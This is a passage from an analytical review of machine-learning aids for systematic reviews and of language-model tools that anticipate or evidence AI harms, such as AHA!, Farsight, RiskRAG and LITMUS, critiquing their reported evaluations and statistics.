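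The run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence that the unread records contain nothing relevant. If a share *p* of the unread records were relevant and the records came in random order, the chance of 50 irrelevant ones in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is 61% when *p* is 1% and 95% when *p* is 0.1%. Even 0.1% of the 9,343 unread records is about nine documents, which is a lot compared with the 21 that the search contributed.

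The 50 records should be the most promising ones left, so if the ranking is good, finding nothing among them is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in a random sample of 50. But a relevant document with unusual wording can be ranked thousands of places lower, and the reviewers will never reach it.

This nearly happened in the Repository. The reviewers had named four key papers, but only three had appeared by the time they met the other three conditions. The fourth was several thousand places away in the ranking. Slattery and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the model, though an ordinary ranking error could have produced the same result.

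The two reviewers then switched to another model, as the SAFE procedure recommends. The new model used sBERT, which turns a text into a vector representing its meaning, and a neural network as the classifier. Both reviewers found the missing paper within the first two records. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row, then used the original kind of model to recheck records they had labelled irrelevant.

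The switch was a sensible safeguard, and it may have brought up other papers that the first model ranked too low. But the reviewers noticed the problem only because they already knew the paper, and they could not have noticed it this way for a paper they had never heard of.

Reviewers can also read a random sample of the unread records, but the sample has to be large. If 300 random records contain nothing relevant, the true share could still be about 1%, since a sample that size would then miss every relevant record about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the Repository, 1% of the 9,343 unread records would be 93 documents. A quicker check uses the 22 documents that came from snowballing and experts. The stopping rule missed any of these that were among the unread records, and the search missed any that the databases never returned.

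### A test of similar settings

Steijger, Thissen and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, measured how many relevant studies reviewers can miss by stopping early. They had already screened 4,690 records by hand for a published scoping review on AI for people with dementia. One of the original reviewers, who had done most of that screening, repeated it twice in ASReview. The two rounds used much the same models as the Repository, and in both the reviewer stopped after screening at least 10% of the records and finding 50 irrelevant ones in a row.

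| | By hand | TF-IDF and naive Bayes | sBERT and neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records labelled at the start | none | 4 | 47 |
| Records screened | 4,690 | 830 | 798 |
| Hours | 19 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| Included studies found | 30 | 16 | 21 |
| Recall | 100% by definition | 53% | 70% |

Both rounds took far less time and missed many of the studies. With only 30 studies, the figures are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the better model runs from 52% to 83%. Even the upper end is below the SAFE procedure's 95% target. Accuracy was 98% in both rounds because nearly all the records were irrelevant.

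Steijger and colleagues did not test the full SAFE procedure. They had no key papers to watch for, and they ran the two models separately instead of one after the other. The Repository's reviewers also read a larger share of their records, about 29%, so their recall was probably higher than either figure in the table. The reviewer may also have caused some of the misses, because a study counted as missed even if the reviewer saw it and this time labelled it irrelevant. Still, the test shows that 50 irrelevant records in a row can be a poor sign that a search is finished.

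### Updates, and what the Repository excludes

The MIT AI Risk Repository has grown since its first edition in August 2024. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the second edition added 13 frameworks, and the third and fourth added nine each. The fourth and latest edition, from December 2025, has 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks. In June 2026, the project's main web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, still listed 74 frameworks.

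The new frameworks came from recommendations, which the team collects from other researchers and through a public form. People recommended 44 documents up to March 2025, and 22 met the criteria. They recommended another 78 over the rest of that year, but only nine met the criteria. The database search dates from April 2024, so the team will miss any later framework that nobody recommends.

Machine learning could be more useful for updating the review than for the original search. The team already has thousands of labelled records, so it could train a classifier on them and use it to rank the new results from a monthly run of the search string. There would be few enough new records for a person to read them all, so no stopping rule would be needed.

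Even a complete Repository would contain few AI-assisted risk tools, because Slattery and colleagues kept documents that propose a classification of risks across several sectors and excluded documents about how to assess risks. They would have excluded a paper on a program that lists the harms of a planned chatbot, unless the paper also proposed a broad classification of risks.

The team added that exclusion after registering the protocol, along with one for documents about a single category of risk. They say they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents, and the change is public, so readers can judge it. A tool's absence from the Repository is not evidence of whether the tool exists. The Repository's classification of risks is still useful to people who build tools, and some of them use it as an input.

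### Language models for extraction

The rapid evidence scan by Saeri and colleagues involved many of the same people. The team chose 13 documents by hand, so screening was not a problem. They started with documents from their own earlier reviews and watched the social media accounts of relevant researchers and organisations for more. Extraction was the hard part because some of the documents are long. A NIST profile of generative AI risks supplied 203 of the 831 mitigations, and a British government paper supplied another 170.

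In an earlier account from July 2025, Saeri and colleagues write that they had planned to rely heavily on language models. They attached a document and gave the model a structured prompt asking it to extract the mitigations. They used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's o3.

The team noticed only partway through that the models were omitting, merging and inventing mitigations. They then went back through the documents to check that every mitigation was in the database and that nothing in the database was made up.

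A mitigation that the model leaves out is harder to catch than one it invents. A person can check for an invented mitigation by searching the document, but has to read the whole document to notice a missing one. That reading is most of the work the model was meant to save, so it is unsurprising that the team ended up extracting by hand.

Classification went better. The researchers gave Claude their draft categories and one mitigation at a time, and asked for the best category, a confidence score and a justification. The prompt also told Claude to flag any mitigation that fitted no category. A researcher then read each answer and accepted or changed it, and others cross-checked the results. Classifications are quicker to check than extractions because the researcher has all the necessary information at hand. However, a researcher who sees a plausible justification first may agree too easily.

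Saeri and colleagues' experience is a reason for caution, but they describe the errors without saying how often they occurred. Their experience is also more than a year old, and newer models may omit and invent less. Reviewers can check a newer model by first extracting items from a few documents by hand and comparing their lists with the model's.

### A language model on a thousand documents

Several of the same researchers later used a language model on a collection too large to check item by item. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) sorted more than 950 laws, standards and similar documents by the risks they cover. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that maintains the collection, reports in a summary of the same title that the researchers first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet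 4.5 for the rest.

Six documents are enough to reject a bad model, but too few to measure how often a good one makes mistakes on rare categories. The pilot found that the welfare of AI systems was one of the least covered subjects. If only a handful of documents deal with a subject, a few wrong labels can double its count or reduce it to zero.

The map now covers over 1,000 documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the map's patterns as indicative and says that people are spot-checking the classifications while a systematic validation study is under way. This is reasonable for an exploratory map, but a systematic review that drew conclusions from the counts would need the validation first.

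### What 222 studies of these tools measured

Evidence on AI in reviews comes mostly from medicine. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, a 2026 scoping review by Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues, covers 222 studies and 65 named tools. Of these studies, 137 dealt with screening titles and abstracts and 58 with data extraction. More than half appeared in 2024, when research on general language models such as GPT-4 grew rapidly.

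This evidence has large gaps. None of the 222 studies compared an older machine-learning tool that ranks records with a tool based on a language model. Ten compared language models with each other, and only one was a randomised trial. Fifty studies reported "sensitivity" and 51 reported "recall", which are the same measure, so at most 101 reported it. Some of the others studied tasks such as writing, where recall makes little sense, but it is the most important measure for screening.

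Only nine studies measured the work saved. They used Work Saved over Sampling (WSS), which is usually the share of records left unread minus the share of relevant studies missed. The subtraction is needed because a reviewer who skipped 30% of the records at random would also expect to miss 30% of the relevant studies, and so would gain nothing.

In the dementia test, the sBERT model left 83% of the records unread but missed nine of the 30 studies (30%), for a WSS of 53%. TF-IDF scored about 36%. WSS is best reported next to recall, because a model can have an attractive WSS and still miss many studies.

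Harasgama and colleagues searched in February 2025, so their review contains little about the language models of 2026. They did not assess the quality of the studies, which is normal in a scoping review. It is also hard to tell how they screened the studies, because according to the abstract two reviewers screened independently, while according to the methods section one person screened titles and abstracts and another screened full texts.

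### How much to automate

The main argument for automating reviews is that they are slow and the literature grows quickly. Harasgama and colleagues cite an estimate that an average systematic review takes 67 weeks, and a case study in which a team with automation tools finished a review in two weeks. A review of AI research that takes more than a year will describe models that people have stopped using.

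But screening is only part of those 67 weeks. In the dementia review, manual screening went at about 247 records an hour. At that speed, one person could read the Repository's 9,343 unread records in 38 hours, although abstracts on AI risk may take longer to judge. On that estimate, the stopping rule saved each reviewer about a working week on a project that has run for more than two years. That is a modest saving to weigh against an unknown number of missed documents.

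Srivastava and colleagues got 41,460 records from the ACM library alone, which would take one person 168 hours to read, or more than four weeks of full-time work. Few teams will do that, and for a search this large, ranking records by predicted relevance to the question is better than keeping whichever ones the database lists first.

Cochrane wants two people to do this work because people make mistakes too. In the Repository, one person assessed most of the full texts, and researchers extracted the risks individually. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that duplicating this work would reduce the risk of error. The quality of human checks on a model's output also depends on how much attention the checker pays.

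Harasgama and colleagues recommend using AI tools as aids to human reviewers, not as replacements, and refer reviewers to the Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis recommendations for how to integrate them properly. Steijger and colleagues followed the PRISMA-trAIce reporting guideline where it applied. For a search with active learning, a reader needs to know at least the model and its settings, the stopping rule and the number of unread records. Slattery and colleagues report all of these, and readers could not otherwise work out how much of their search went unread.

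In a review of AI-assisted risk tools, the safest way to save time with machine learning is probably to change the order of the work. Ranking papers by likely relevance lets reviewers find most of the relevant ones in the first few days and begin extraction while they read the rest. After a person has extracted the data, a language model can also list items that the person may have missed. Checking an invented item then takes about a minute, and an item that the model omits is usually already on the person's list.

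## AHA!, Farsight, ExploreGen and RiskRAG: language models that list possible harms

Researchers have built several tools that use language models to list harms that a planned AI system might cause, and four of them are among the eight studies that Govers and colleagues kept in their review. A person can't check such a list against a source document, as they could with items extracted from one, because the harms haven't happened yet. AHA! and Farsight list harms. ExploreGen lists uses of a technology and gives each one a legal risk level, and RiskRAG collects risks that people have already reported for similar models. All four date from 2023 to 2025 and ran on models that are now several generations old, so their output is a poor guide to what current models would write. Their structure is less dated, and later tools build on it.

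### AHA!: a grid of people and failures

AHA! (short for Anticipating Harms of AI) grew out of the ethical matrix, a table that ethicists devised for thinking through biotechnology in food production. Each row is a stakeholder, meaning a person or group that the technology affects. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, made each column a way in which an AI system can fail, and automated much of the work of filling in the cells:

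1. The user describes the planned system in a sentence or two and chooses the failures to consider.
2. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests stakeholders. Some deal with the system directly, such as job applicants, and others only feel its effects, such as their families.
3. The program writes a vignette for each cell, which is a short fictional situation that addresses the reader as the stakeholder. For example, you are an applicant, the system has wrongly found you unqualified, and you may be harmed because …
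4. Crowd workers and GPT-3 separately finish the sentence.
5. People can then sort the answers into categories of harm.

The vignettes say "you" because crowd workers in early trials seemed to engage more deeply when they imagined themselves in the situation.

The table below shows part of such a grid for the earlier job-ranking program, where a recruiter reads only the top thirty applications. The answers are invented for illustration.

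| Stakeholder | A good applicant ranks below thirtieth | An unsuitable applicant ranks in the top thirty |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | "I assume I'm not good enough and stop applying for jobs at this level." | "I get a job I can't do and lose it within three months." |
| The applicant's family | "We fall behind with the rent." | "We move to another city for a job that doesn't last." |
| The recruiter | "I interview thirty people, hire nobody and have to advertise again." | "My manager blames me for a bad hire." |

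The unfinished sentence is worded as if the stakeholder is always harmed, which doesn't fit every cell. For example, if the program wrongly ranks a good applicant fortieth, someone else gets an interview. A model that has to explain how this harms the person who got the interview will make up a harm.

Buçinca and colleagues tried AHA! on five imaginary systems, for screening CVs, deciding on loans, moderating social media posts, scanning staff emails for toxic language and diagnosing a disease from medical records. Each system had a grid of vignettes, with a row for each stakeholder and sixteen columns. The columns combined four two-way choices: a false positive or a false negative, a single error or repeated ones, an extreme error or an unspecified one, and a kind of harm that was named (such as financial strain) or left open. The hiring grid had eleven stakeholders and therefore 176 cells.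 Three crowd workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed it three times. In total, 98 crowd workers took part, and there were 4,113 examples of harm across the five grids.

The researchers coded only 7% of the examples as not meaningful, mostly because they made no sense. This test is easy to pass, because an example only has to describe a harm that fits the system, however unlikely. The kinds of harm also differed between systems in sensible ways. Examples for hiring and loans mainly described lost opportunities and lost money, while those for the two systems that detect toxic language more often described legal trouble and damaged reputations.

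Switching between false positives and false negatives usually changed the kinds of harm, and so did naming a harm in the vignette. Whether the error was repeated or extreme made no detectable difference, although these two choices together quadruple the size of the grid, and the hiring grid would have only 44 cells without them. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that their wording was too subtle, because some vignettes signalled repeated errors only by changing "a post" to "posts".

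They also report that crowd workers and GPT-3 together found a wider range of harms than either did alone. In the hiring scenario, the crowd produced an average of 11.1 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3 produced 10.9, and the two together produced 13.6. But the combined set had six answers per vignette and each separate set had three, so the combined set would probably have contained more kinds of harm regardless of who wrote the answers. A comparison with six answers from GPT-3 alone would have been fairer. It would also have been useful because the crowd took a lot of work to manage, and the researchers rejected and replaced about 40% of its responses.

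### From thinking up harms to reviewing them

To test whether the lists were useful, Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each participant brainstormed about one of the systems unaided and then read the harms AHA! listed for it. All nine found plausible harms in the list that they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the content moderators, whose work is stressful, and another said that the other applicants in a hiring process are easy to overlook. The study had no comparison condition, so an empty grid or a colleague's notes might have helped just as much.

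Some participants worried that AHA! would replace one hard task with another. A policy specialist said the tool might generate so many harms that the hard part would be picking out the ones a team could act on. The 4,113 examples average about 820 per system, which would take one person nearly seven hours to read at half a minute each. Sorting the examples into categories makes them easier to skim, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

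Buçinca and colleagues reply that AHA! could help prioritise harms, for example if crowd workers rated how severe each one would be. However, they are wary of automating prioritisation because it depends on values. Their participants disagreed about severity scores. One wanted them because product teams have limited resources, while another asked whose values they would reflect.

Long lists can also mislead. One participant imagined telling an executive that a system had 700 legal issues to get a bigger legal budget. The number of examples depends mainly on how many cells the grid has and how often the model fills each one, so the tool could also list 700 examples for a harmless system.

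A related worry is that teams would stop thinking for themselves. Some participants saw AHA! as a starting point for product teams with no training in the subject. Others wanted teams to brainstorm first, so that they would learn how to do it and not just copy the tool's answers into a form. Buçinca and colleagues side with the second group and recommend AHA! mainly as a check afterwards. This advice is sensible, but they didn't test it, because every participant in their interviews brainstormed before seeing the list.

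AHA! also covers only harms caused by system failures. It omits harms from systems that work as intended, from misuse, and from systems given impossible tasks, such as predicting criminality from a face. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge all three gaps.

### Farsight: warnings beside a prompt

AHA! finishes its list of harms before the user reviews it, whereas *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) lets the user change the list while the model is writing it. Farsight is for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model, many of whom are not AI experts. In an early design study with ten Google employees, none of the six without responsible AI expertise usually thought about harms while writing prompts. The researchers therefore put Farsight inside the prompt editor, where it shows more detail as the user clicks through.

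Farsight always shows a small alert symbol. Each time the user runs the prompt, Farsight converts it into a vector and compares it with the vectors of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases where AI systems caused harm. The symbol shows how many reports are similar enough to count as relevant, and becomes more conspicuous as that number rises. Wang and colleagues describe the number as a stand-in for risk, but it mostly reflects how often the press has covered similar-sounding systems. A dangerous application in a field that journalists ignore would trigger no warning.

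Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with headlines of the related incidents and a few possible uses of the application, each with one harm. A language model writes the uses and sorts them into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse. The version in the paper ran on Google's PaLM 2.

From there, the user can open a tree diagram. The model first summarises the prompt, and the user corrects the summary. Clicking on the summary produces possible uses, clicking on a use produces stakeholders, and clicking on a stakeholder produces harms. The user can edit or delete anything, add new entries, rate how severe a harm is, and have the model rewrite everything below a changed entry.

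For a prompt that detects toxic language, Farsight sometimes suggested that personnel departments might use it to screen job applicants and could unfairly reject some of them. One participant built on this suggestion, realizing that the classifier was more likely to reject people from under-represented groups and so would hurt the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

The evaluation was more demanding than AHA!'s interviews. Wang and colleagues recruited 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers, and randomly gave each one of three aids, with 14 people per aid. One was Farsight, and another was Farsight Lite, which has the alert symbol and sidebar but no tree. The third was a guide made from existing resources, with Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise and a list of twenty kinds of harm. All participants did three tasks:

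1. They spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser with no help.
2. They spent up to 25 minutes on the toxic-language detector with their assigned aid.
3. They spent up to ten minutes on an article summariser, again with no help.

In the last task, people who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. People who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. No language model helped with the last task, so users of both Farsight versions must have learned something from the tool. But they did that task soon after using it, and nobody tested them again weeks later.

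Of the 42 participants, 28 did another task with a different aid, so each of these 28 used both the guide and one version of Farsight. They listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This difference is less impressive than it looks, because the Farsight totals include harms that the model wrote and participants only selected, whereas participants using the guide had to think of every harm themselves.

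### Whether the extra harms were worth having

Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated how likely and how severe the 989 collected harms were. Three raters judged each harm without knowing which aid had produced it. Average likelihood and severity did not differ significantly between the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people using Farsight found more harms of about the same quality. If so, that favours Farsight, since a longer list with the same average severity contains more serious harms in total.

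The ratings are so unreliable that they could easily hide a real difference between the aids. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 means no better than chance. For example, when one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters scored the severity of this harm 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Wang and colleagues accept that the ratings are only a first step, but they don't expect better raters to solve the problem, because people with different experience will honestly disagree about harms. They would prefer to involve the people whom an application might affect.

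The benefit of the tree is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that full Farsight was more effective than Farsight Lite on every measure, but their figure for unaided harms was lower for full Farsight (2.42) than for Farsight Lite (3.00). The tree may have changed what people thought about rather than how much they wrote. After using it, more participants considered people who don't use the application and harms that lead to further harms.

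Participants also complained that some incidents were too general to be useful and that some uses were far-fetched, such as scammers using a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Other participants defended the odd suggestions because they prompted better ideas. The designers reply that users can delete far-fetched suggestions. This is reasonable when users know enough to recognise nonsense, but Farsight is partly meant for people who don't.

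Other participants found a long list of harms upsetting when it came with no advice on what to do. One argued that people have limited empathy, which a tool could use up on the wrong problems. Wang and colleagues had left out mitigation because they consider it an open research question for applications of this kind. After the study, they added links to safety resources for users who export their lists of harms. They did not measure whether anyone later changed a prompt or abandoned an application.

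### ExploreGen: uses and their legal risk level

Participants in the Farsight study most often said that the hardest part of the exercise was imagining how people would use an application. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on that step. It takes a technology, such as facial recognition, and generates realistic uses for it, each with a risk level under the EU AI Act.

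According to *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), ExploreGen covers 46 domains and describes each use in five parts. For the job-ranking program, the domain would be employment, the purpose would be to shortlist applicants and the capability would be ranking CVs. The deployer would be the company, and the subjects would be the applicants.

This detail matters because duties under the AI Act mostly depend on how a system is used. Unlocking your phone with your face and picking people out of a crowd for the police both use facial recognition, but the law treats them very differently. The Act bans some uses and sets strict duties for others it classes as high-risk, such as using software to filter job applications.

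Herdel and colleagues tested ExploreGen on facial recognition and analysis in nine user studies with 25 AI practitioners. The practitioners found the uses it generated realistic and rated 94.5% of its risk classifications as accurate. Many of the uses were new to them, which is some evidence that the tool extended their thinking.

The 94.5% figure reflects the practitioners' opinion of the labels and doesn't establish how a regulator or court would decide. It also counts all mistakes equally, although labelling a banned use as harmless is much worse than the reverse. Facial recognition may also be fairly easy to classify because the Act explicitly mentions several uses of it. A technology the Act doesn't mention would require more interpretation.

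A legal risk level such as "high-risk" determines which rules a company must follow, but it doesn't identify who might be hurt or how. ExploreGen therefore works best as the first stage of another tool, and RiskRAG uses it this way.

### RiskRAG: risks that people have already reported

Rao and colleagues object that most earlier tools rely on whatever a language model produces, and the model can invent things and may lack knowledge of the field. AHA! and Farsight also start from an application and ignore which model runs it, so their lists are too general. For example, two image generators might have the same purpose, but if only one was trained on data containing pornography, that one is more likely to produce it.

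RiskRAG is meant to solve both problems with retrieval. It takes a description of an AI model and retrieves information from model cards and incidents. A model card is the page on which developers document a model's purpose, training and limitations. Rao and colleagues collected more than 460,000 of them from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Only 14% of these cards had a risk-related section, and 96% of those sections were copies of another card's. They kept 2,672 cards and added 649 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

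RiskRAG then builds its report in these steps:

1. It finds the model cards and incidents whose text is most similar to the description.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrites their risks as short phrases that begin with a verb, and sorts them by type of harm.
3. ExploreGen suggests uses for the model, and RiskRAG attaches each risk to one of the four likeliest.
4. GPT-4o extracts mitigations from the same cards and matches them to the risks.
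5. RiskRAG ranks the risks, with higher places for those that affect more of the uses or have already caused an incident.

One risk in the paper is that a text generator "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". The matching mitigation is to filter out irrelevant or inappropriate suggestions. That is the right idea, but a developer would still have to work out how to build the filter.

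Retrieval makes RiskRAG less likely to invent risks, but it still can, because GPT-4o adapts each retrieved risk to the new model. For example, if a similar model card lists under-representation of other cultures as a risk of training on English, RiskRAG can turn this into a risk for non-Chinese cultures when a model is trained on Chinese. The new risk is plausible, but no one has observed it in that model. RiskRAG also generalises from incidents. Many incident reports don't name the underlying model, so RiskRAG links each incident to models that do the same kind of task. A glitch that made ChatGPT produce nonsense would therefore count as a risk for other text generators.

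To test the retrieval, Rao and colleagues took the most downloaded model cards, 215 of which contained risks, and gave RiskRAG only the model descriptions. They then compared the risks it retrieved with those on the actual cards. A program counted two risks as the same if their wording was close enough in meaning. The results for the retrieval model that they chose depended on how many similar cards it fetched:

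| Similar cards fetched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.78 |

Rao and colleagues settled on ten cards. With ten, RiskRAG recovered three quarters of the risks on the original card, but four fifths of the risks it retrieved were not on that card. TF-IDF, applied to single words and word pairs, scored about the same as the more sophisticated vectors (precision 0.21, recall 0.75). The researchers preferred the vectors because these retrieved a wider range of risks for the models they checked by hand.

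The RiskRAG researchers argue that the low precision is partly unfair, because even popular model cards are incomplete. The card for FLAN-T5, a text model from Google, lists biased training data and harmful content. RiskRAG added misinformation and poor support for some languages, which are real concerns for such a model. When the researchers read the results for ten popular models, they judged most of the extra risks relevant. The test also left out the later step in which GPT-4o removes risks that don't apply. But recall may be inflated, because the team removed only exact copies of risk sections and may have left in lightly edited ones.

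In the first user study, 50 developers each wrote two emails asking a manager to approve a language model for a hiring chatbot, one using the risk sections of the original model card and the other using a RiskRAG report. Most developers (74%) preferred the RiskRAG report. On five-point scales, they rated it about one point higher than the card, including for how well it covered the risks and how clearly it explained what to do about them. These results are all opinions about the report, and a blind comparison of the emails would have shown whether the developers also described the risks more accurately.

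In a second study, 115 participants (38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals) chose between two similar models for a task in the media industry. With RiskRAG, they justified their choice better and decided more cautiously, according to Rao and colleagues. However, caution is only an improvement if the risks are real, and choosing a model in a study is easier than changing plans at work.

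Both studies compared RiskRAG's report with an ordinary model card. RiskRAG's report was better organised, tied each risk to a use and included mitigations, any of which could explain why people liked it. To find out whether retrieval itself helps, the researchers would need to compare RiskRAG's report with one that GPT-4o wrote in the same format but without any sources.

### Shorter lists and reluctant readers

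Some newer tools produce fewer harms at a time. The team workshop tool built by Govers and colleagues prompts GPT-4.1 to write a single risk in fewer than ten words. The prompt asks for specificity and includes an example to avoid ("Creates bias in the system") and one to imitate, about a program that misjudges CVs with non-English names. One short risk is much easier to review than 800 examples, although a team may never ask for the one that matters. *RiskLens* (2026) continues the other approach, basing each risk on a documented incident.

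Neither change helps if the team isn't interested. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who volunteer to test a responsible AI tool probably care about the subject already, and that earlier studies did not account for this. Farsight's participants were not experts, but they had volunteered.

Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates and training for responsible AI. The data scientists mostly ignored these resources. One said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to, and another team filled them in after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied. Data scientists who work this way would treat a better list of harms as more paperwork.

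The researchers replace the list with what they call *sticky stories*, short narratives about harms that the reader's own product could cause. A system built on language models writes the stories, which should be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the reader's work. In one story, a program schedules lift repairs according to how much people use each lift. Only one person, a disabled employee, uses the accessible lift, so the program keeps postponing that lift's maintenance until one day the lift traps him for hours.

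Human and AI raters found 99% of the sticky stories severe and 78% surprising, compared with 68% and 35% of stories from a plain prompt like those used in earlier work. Nahar and colleagues then tested both kinds of story with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms, and came up with five times as many new categories of harm and 3.5 times as many subcategories.

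These effects are large for a small study, but ratios like these can look dramatic if the comparison group hardly engaged. Still, a reader may get more from thinking about one story for ten minutes than from skimming hundreds of examples. The drawback is that the stories are designed to be severe and surprising. The lift story is just as memorable if such a failure almost never happens, so a team that takes it seriously still has to find out how likely the failure is in its own system.

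## LITMUS and RiskLens: tying a risk to documented evidence

A team can start assessing a suggested harm by looking at what has gone wrong elsewhere. Two tools from 2026 automate that search. LITMUS takes a use case and a kind of risk and looks for published evidence that the risk applies. RiskLens takes a product and ranks past incidents by how relevant they are to it. Farsight and RiskRAG also retrieve incidents, but they rely mainly on similar wording and don't look for evidence against a risk.

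### How LITMUS checks a claim

*LITMUS* (Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues, 2026) adapts a fact-checking method from *FactReasoner* (2025), whose program splits a language model's answer into single statements, searches for evidence on each one and calculates how probable it is given that evidence. This suits a statement such as "the bridge opened in 1932". But well-informed experts can disagree about whether discrimination is a risk in a car's voice control, because they can disagree about which harms are worth considering. Tirupathi and colleagues don't claim to settle such questions with LITMUS, which collects evidence for people to use in making the judgement.

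It works in five steps:

1. LITMUS takes a use case, *u*, and one of the 24 kinds of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository's classification, *r*. It writes the claim "*r* is a risk in *u*".
2. A language model splits the claim into sub-claims about parts of the use case. For voice control in a car, one sub-claim is about speech commands and another is about the language understanding behind them.
3. LITMUS searches the web for passages about each sub-claim.
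4. It estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts the sub-claim, and combines these estimates into a probability that the sub-claim is true.
5. It works out the share of sub-claims that the evidence supports. If the share is above 0.5, the verdict is "supporting", and otherwise it is "contradicting".

The verdict and its sources go on a risk card for the use case. Checking one risk for a use case takes two to three minutes on a laptop, so checking all 24 takes about an hour.

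As a simplified example of the fourth step, suppose LITMUS starts from even odds, treats the passages as independent and assigns each one a 90% probability of supporting the sub-claim. Each passage then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9. One passage gives a probability of 90%, two give almost 99%, and five give more than 99.99%. A supporting passage and an equally strong contradicting one cancel out, leaving the probability at 50%.

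Many loosely related passages can therefore produce a probability close to 1. In the published example about discrimination in a car's voice control, LITMUS found 14 passages, rated each at 90% and arrived at an average probability of 0.999999. Judging by their titles, only one of the 14 is about speech recognition. Most of the others are about self-driving cars or AI bias in general. They include a Forbes article and a software company's guide, although according to the abstract the evidence comes from peer-reviewed literature.

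Another example card covers a system that analyses vehicle fleet data. LITMUS gives the risk of exposure to toxic content a probability of 0.98, based on a warning in one source that training data from public websites often contains toxic material. The card doesn't establish that the fleet system uses such data. The probability describes how well the evidence supports the claim, and LITMUS does not estimate how likely or severe the harm is.

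### The test on 320 pairs

Tirupathi and colleagues used 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database to get pairs of systems and risks in which the risk was real. A language model rewrote each incident as a short, anonymous description of the system before anything went wrong. No database lists risks that don't apply to a system, so the researchers had ChatGPT invent 120 pairs of that kind, five for each kind of risk. One of them matches environmental harm with an offline spell-checker that has a fixed dictionary.

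LITMUS was tested against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with two wordings of each claim. The positive wording states that the risk is associated with the use case, and the negative wording states that it is not. A reliable checker should reach the same conclusion about the risk from either wording.

| Wording | Program | True positives | False positives | False negatives | True negatives | F1 |
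|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | GPT-OSS-120B | 199 | 32 | 1 | 88 | 0.92 |
| Positive | LITMUS | 196 | 33 | 4 | 87 | 0.91 |
| Negative | GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 55 | 0 | 65 | 0.88 |
| Negative | LITMUS | 177 | 11 | 23 | 109 | 0.91 |

The two programs are about equal with the positive wording. With the negative wording, GPT-OSS-120B has 55 false positives and LITMUS has 11. The figures for LITMUS in the last row work out as follows:

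precision = 177 / (177 + 11) = 0.94

recall = 177 / (177 + 23) = 0.89

F1 = 2 × 177 / (2 × 177 + 11 + 23) = 0.91

accuracy = (177 + 109) / 320 = 0.89

The paper prints an accuracy of 0.94 for this row, perhaps because somebody copied the precision into the wrong column.

LITMUS appears to be sensitive to how a claim is worded, although Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that it is not. When the wording changed from positive to negative, LITMUS had 22 fewer false positives and 19 more false negatives, so it must have changed its conclusion on at least 41 of the 320 pairs, compared with at least 24 for GPT-OSS-120B. LITMUS's F1 stayed at 0.91 because the two changes offset each other. With the negative wording, LITMUS avoided many false positives but missed 23 real risks, while GPT-OSS-120B missed none.

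An F1 of 0.91 is also less impressive given that always answering "risk" would score 0.77 on these pairs. In practice, most of the 24 risks may not apply to a given system. If only four did, then at the error rates for the positive wording, LITMUS would find nearly all four and wrongly add five or six others, so more than half of the risks on the card would be wrong.

The pairs may also have been unusually easy, because every real risk came with a description of an actual AI system and every absent risk came with a system that ChatGPT had invented. A harder test would ask experts which of the 24 risks apply to the same real system. LITMUS also searched the live web, so it may have found press coverage of the incident behind a description, which would not exist for a new product.

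The clearest advantage of LITMUS is that its sources exist, because it takes them from search results. The researchers checked 75 citations from GPT-OSS-120B and found that only a third had the exact title of a real work. Fewer than a fifth had the right author, year, venue and link. However, a language model with its own search tool would have been a stronger baseline, and LITMUS ran on a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pipeline.

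### The Zillow error and the human check

LITMUS can find real sources that are the wrong evidence for a risk. According to *Incident 149* in the AI Incident Database, the property company Zillow's pricing tool allegedly failed to forecast house prices three to six months ahead in a fast-changing market. Zillow closed the division that bought and resold houses, and laid off a few thousand people. LITMUS was given an anonymous description of a model that forecasts house prices, along with the risk "lack of capability or robustness". It found sources reporting that machine learning predicts house prices very accurately, and its verdict was "contradicting".

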